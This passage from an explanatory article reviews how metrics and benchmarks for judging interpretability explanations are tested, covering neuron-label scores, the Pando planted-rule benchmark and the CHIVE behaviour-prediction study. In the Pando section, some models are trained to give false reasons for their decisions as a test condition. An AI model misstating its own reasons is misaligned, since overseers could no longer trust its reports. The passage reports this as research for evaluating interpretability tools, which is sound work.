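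| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label (recall) | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron (precision) | Pictures in both groups ÷ pictures in either (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, recall can't distinguish the correct label "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and precision can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Researchers often check a label only on the inputs that activate a neuron most, which amounts to measuring recall and so doesn't catch labels that are too broad.

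Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. One removed a random half of the inputs that fit the correct label, and the other added random inputs until the list was twice as long. They put every metric on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for more than 90 percent of neurons in both tests, on real networks and on simulated neurons that matched their labels perfectly.

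Only 5 of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never fell when the researchers added inputs. Accuracy fell for only 24 percent of real neurons when the researchers removed inputs.

Most failures happened because neurons tend to respond to few inputs. If a neuron responds to one input in 2,000, doubling the list of inputs its label covers adds one error per 2,000 inputs. Accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995, which is too small a drop to count, while the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, falls from 1 to 0.67.

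The way a scorer chooses its test inputs can make a good metric less reliable. Correlation fell for 99.9 percent of real neurons after the researchers added inputs, but for only 60 percent when half of the test inputs were strongly activating. Some widely used automated scorers choose their inputs this way.

As a second check, the researchers used neurons whose concepts they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, and measured how reliably each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking would score 1. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, while a version that uses only the order of the activations scored 0.09.

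Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric. IoU passes both tests, yet a degenerate "label" that listed every input on which the neuron activates would have a perfect IoU on those inputs. The tests damage a correct explanation, so they show only how a scorer treats explanations that are nearly right, and a lookup table is not close to a correct explanation.

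To test a scorer on accounts of a mechanism, designers could make an account worse and check that its score falls. They could remove a component that matters, add one that doesn't, swap the roles of two components, or change "largest" to "second largest". Some established measures would fail this test. Adding an irrelevant component doesn't lower a causal scrubbing score, and the faithfulness measure of Wang and colleagues improved when they left the backup heads and two opposing heads out of their indirect-object circuit.

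### Predicting decisions from a planted rule

A scorer can measure whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the network will do next, instead of judging the explanation directly. Zhong and colleagues built *Pando*, which uses hidden yes-or-no rules, for this purpose.

They varied what the models said about their own decisions. Some models learned only to decide, some also learned to give the true reason, and others learned to give a false reason based on irrelevant facts. An agent with an interpretability tool may succeed only because the model would have revealed the rule without the tool. Every agent therefore saw the same ten decisions, and most got one extra source of information. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the remaining inputs.

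| Help beyond the ten decisions | Model gives no reason | Model gives true reason | Model gives false reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Answer of the most similar stored input | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| Vote among decision trees that fit | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

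(The figures are percentages of correct predictions. The last two rows use no language model.)

Relevance patching traces a decision back through the network and estimates how much each fact contributed. It gave the largest gain when the model's output contained no reason or a false one. A simpler gradient-based method also helped, but the other tools made little difference.

A whole-model account can't score well here, because GPT-4.1 has to apply a rule stated in words and can't apply "run the model". The table of stored answers usually does badly, but it scored 59.0 percent on the hardest rules, which used four facts, compared with 57.2 for the agent with no extra help and 60.8 for relevance patching. A scorer that used only these rules would barely separate a table from the best tool.

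The vote among decision trees is a greater worry. It searches for trees that match the ten known decisions without using the model's internals, yet it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching when the models gave false reasons. It had the advantage of assuming that the hidden rule was a decision tree, but a submitter who guesses the right family of rules can get the same advantage.

Zhong and colleagues could separate the two better because they knew which facts each rule used. They scored each method on how well it picked out those facts, penalizing both missed facts and wrongly included ones. When the models gave no reason, relevance patching scored 78 percent, the tree vote 68 and the agent without help 62. This still doesn't test a full account of the mechanism. The researchers trained the models to follow the rules and don't claim that the models store them as trees.

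### Predicting natural behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues use behaviour that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd responses to ordinary prompts and then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After CHIVE renamed the parameters to *a* and *b*, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

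Each such experiment becomes a claim that a specific edit changes how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible because the investigating agent thought them worth testing. A predictor then reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true, with or without a tool for reading the model's activations.

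The tools did not help with either of two target models, or with predictors from any of three companies. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on the prompts and settings, but the tools still did not help. They usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom how the two were connected. One tool, which puts activations into words, stated the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the true claims.

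A whole-model account would easily get the top score, since anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. The researchers therefore let predictors read activations but not change them or run new prompts. This rule also excludes activation patching and other legitimate methods that depend on interventions. The best achievable score under this rule is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The scorer can't be checked by submitting a correct account, because none is known.

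A network trained on examples can also score well without stating any explanation. Karvonen and colleagues trained two language models on the results of earlier experiments, and both came close to Claude Opus 4.8 at telling true claims from false ones. To test whether a model had an advantage in predicting itself, they also trained Llama 3.1 8B on results about Qwen3 8B, and vice versa. Each did as well as the model trained on results about itself.

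The result can also depend on which model reads the explanation. When the researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour in words, the explanations helped weaker models predict the outcomes of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations included confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A scorer that used only a weaker model as the reader would have shown an improvement.

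A test of whether an explanation is useful therefore needs its own controls, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns. At a minimum, the designers should report how well the same reader predicts with no explanation, with a table of known answers, and with an explanation that the same method produced for a random network. Karvonen and colleagues note that published case studies of AI models often omit even the baseline with no explanation, so nobody can tell how much the tools added to what the transcript already showed.
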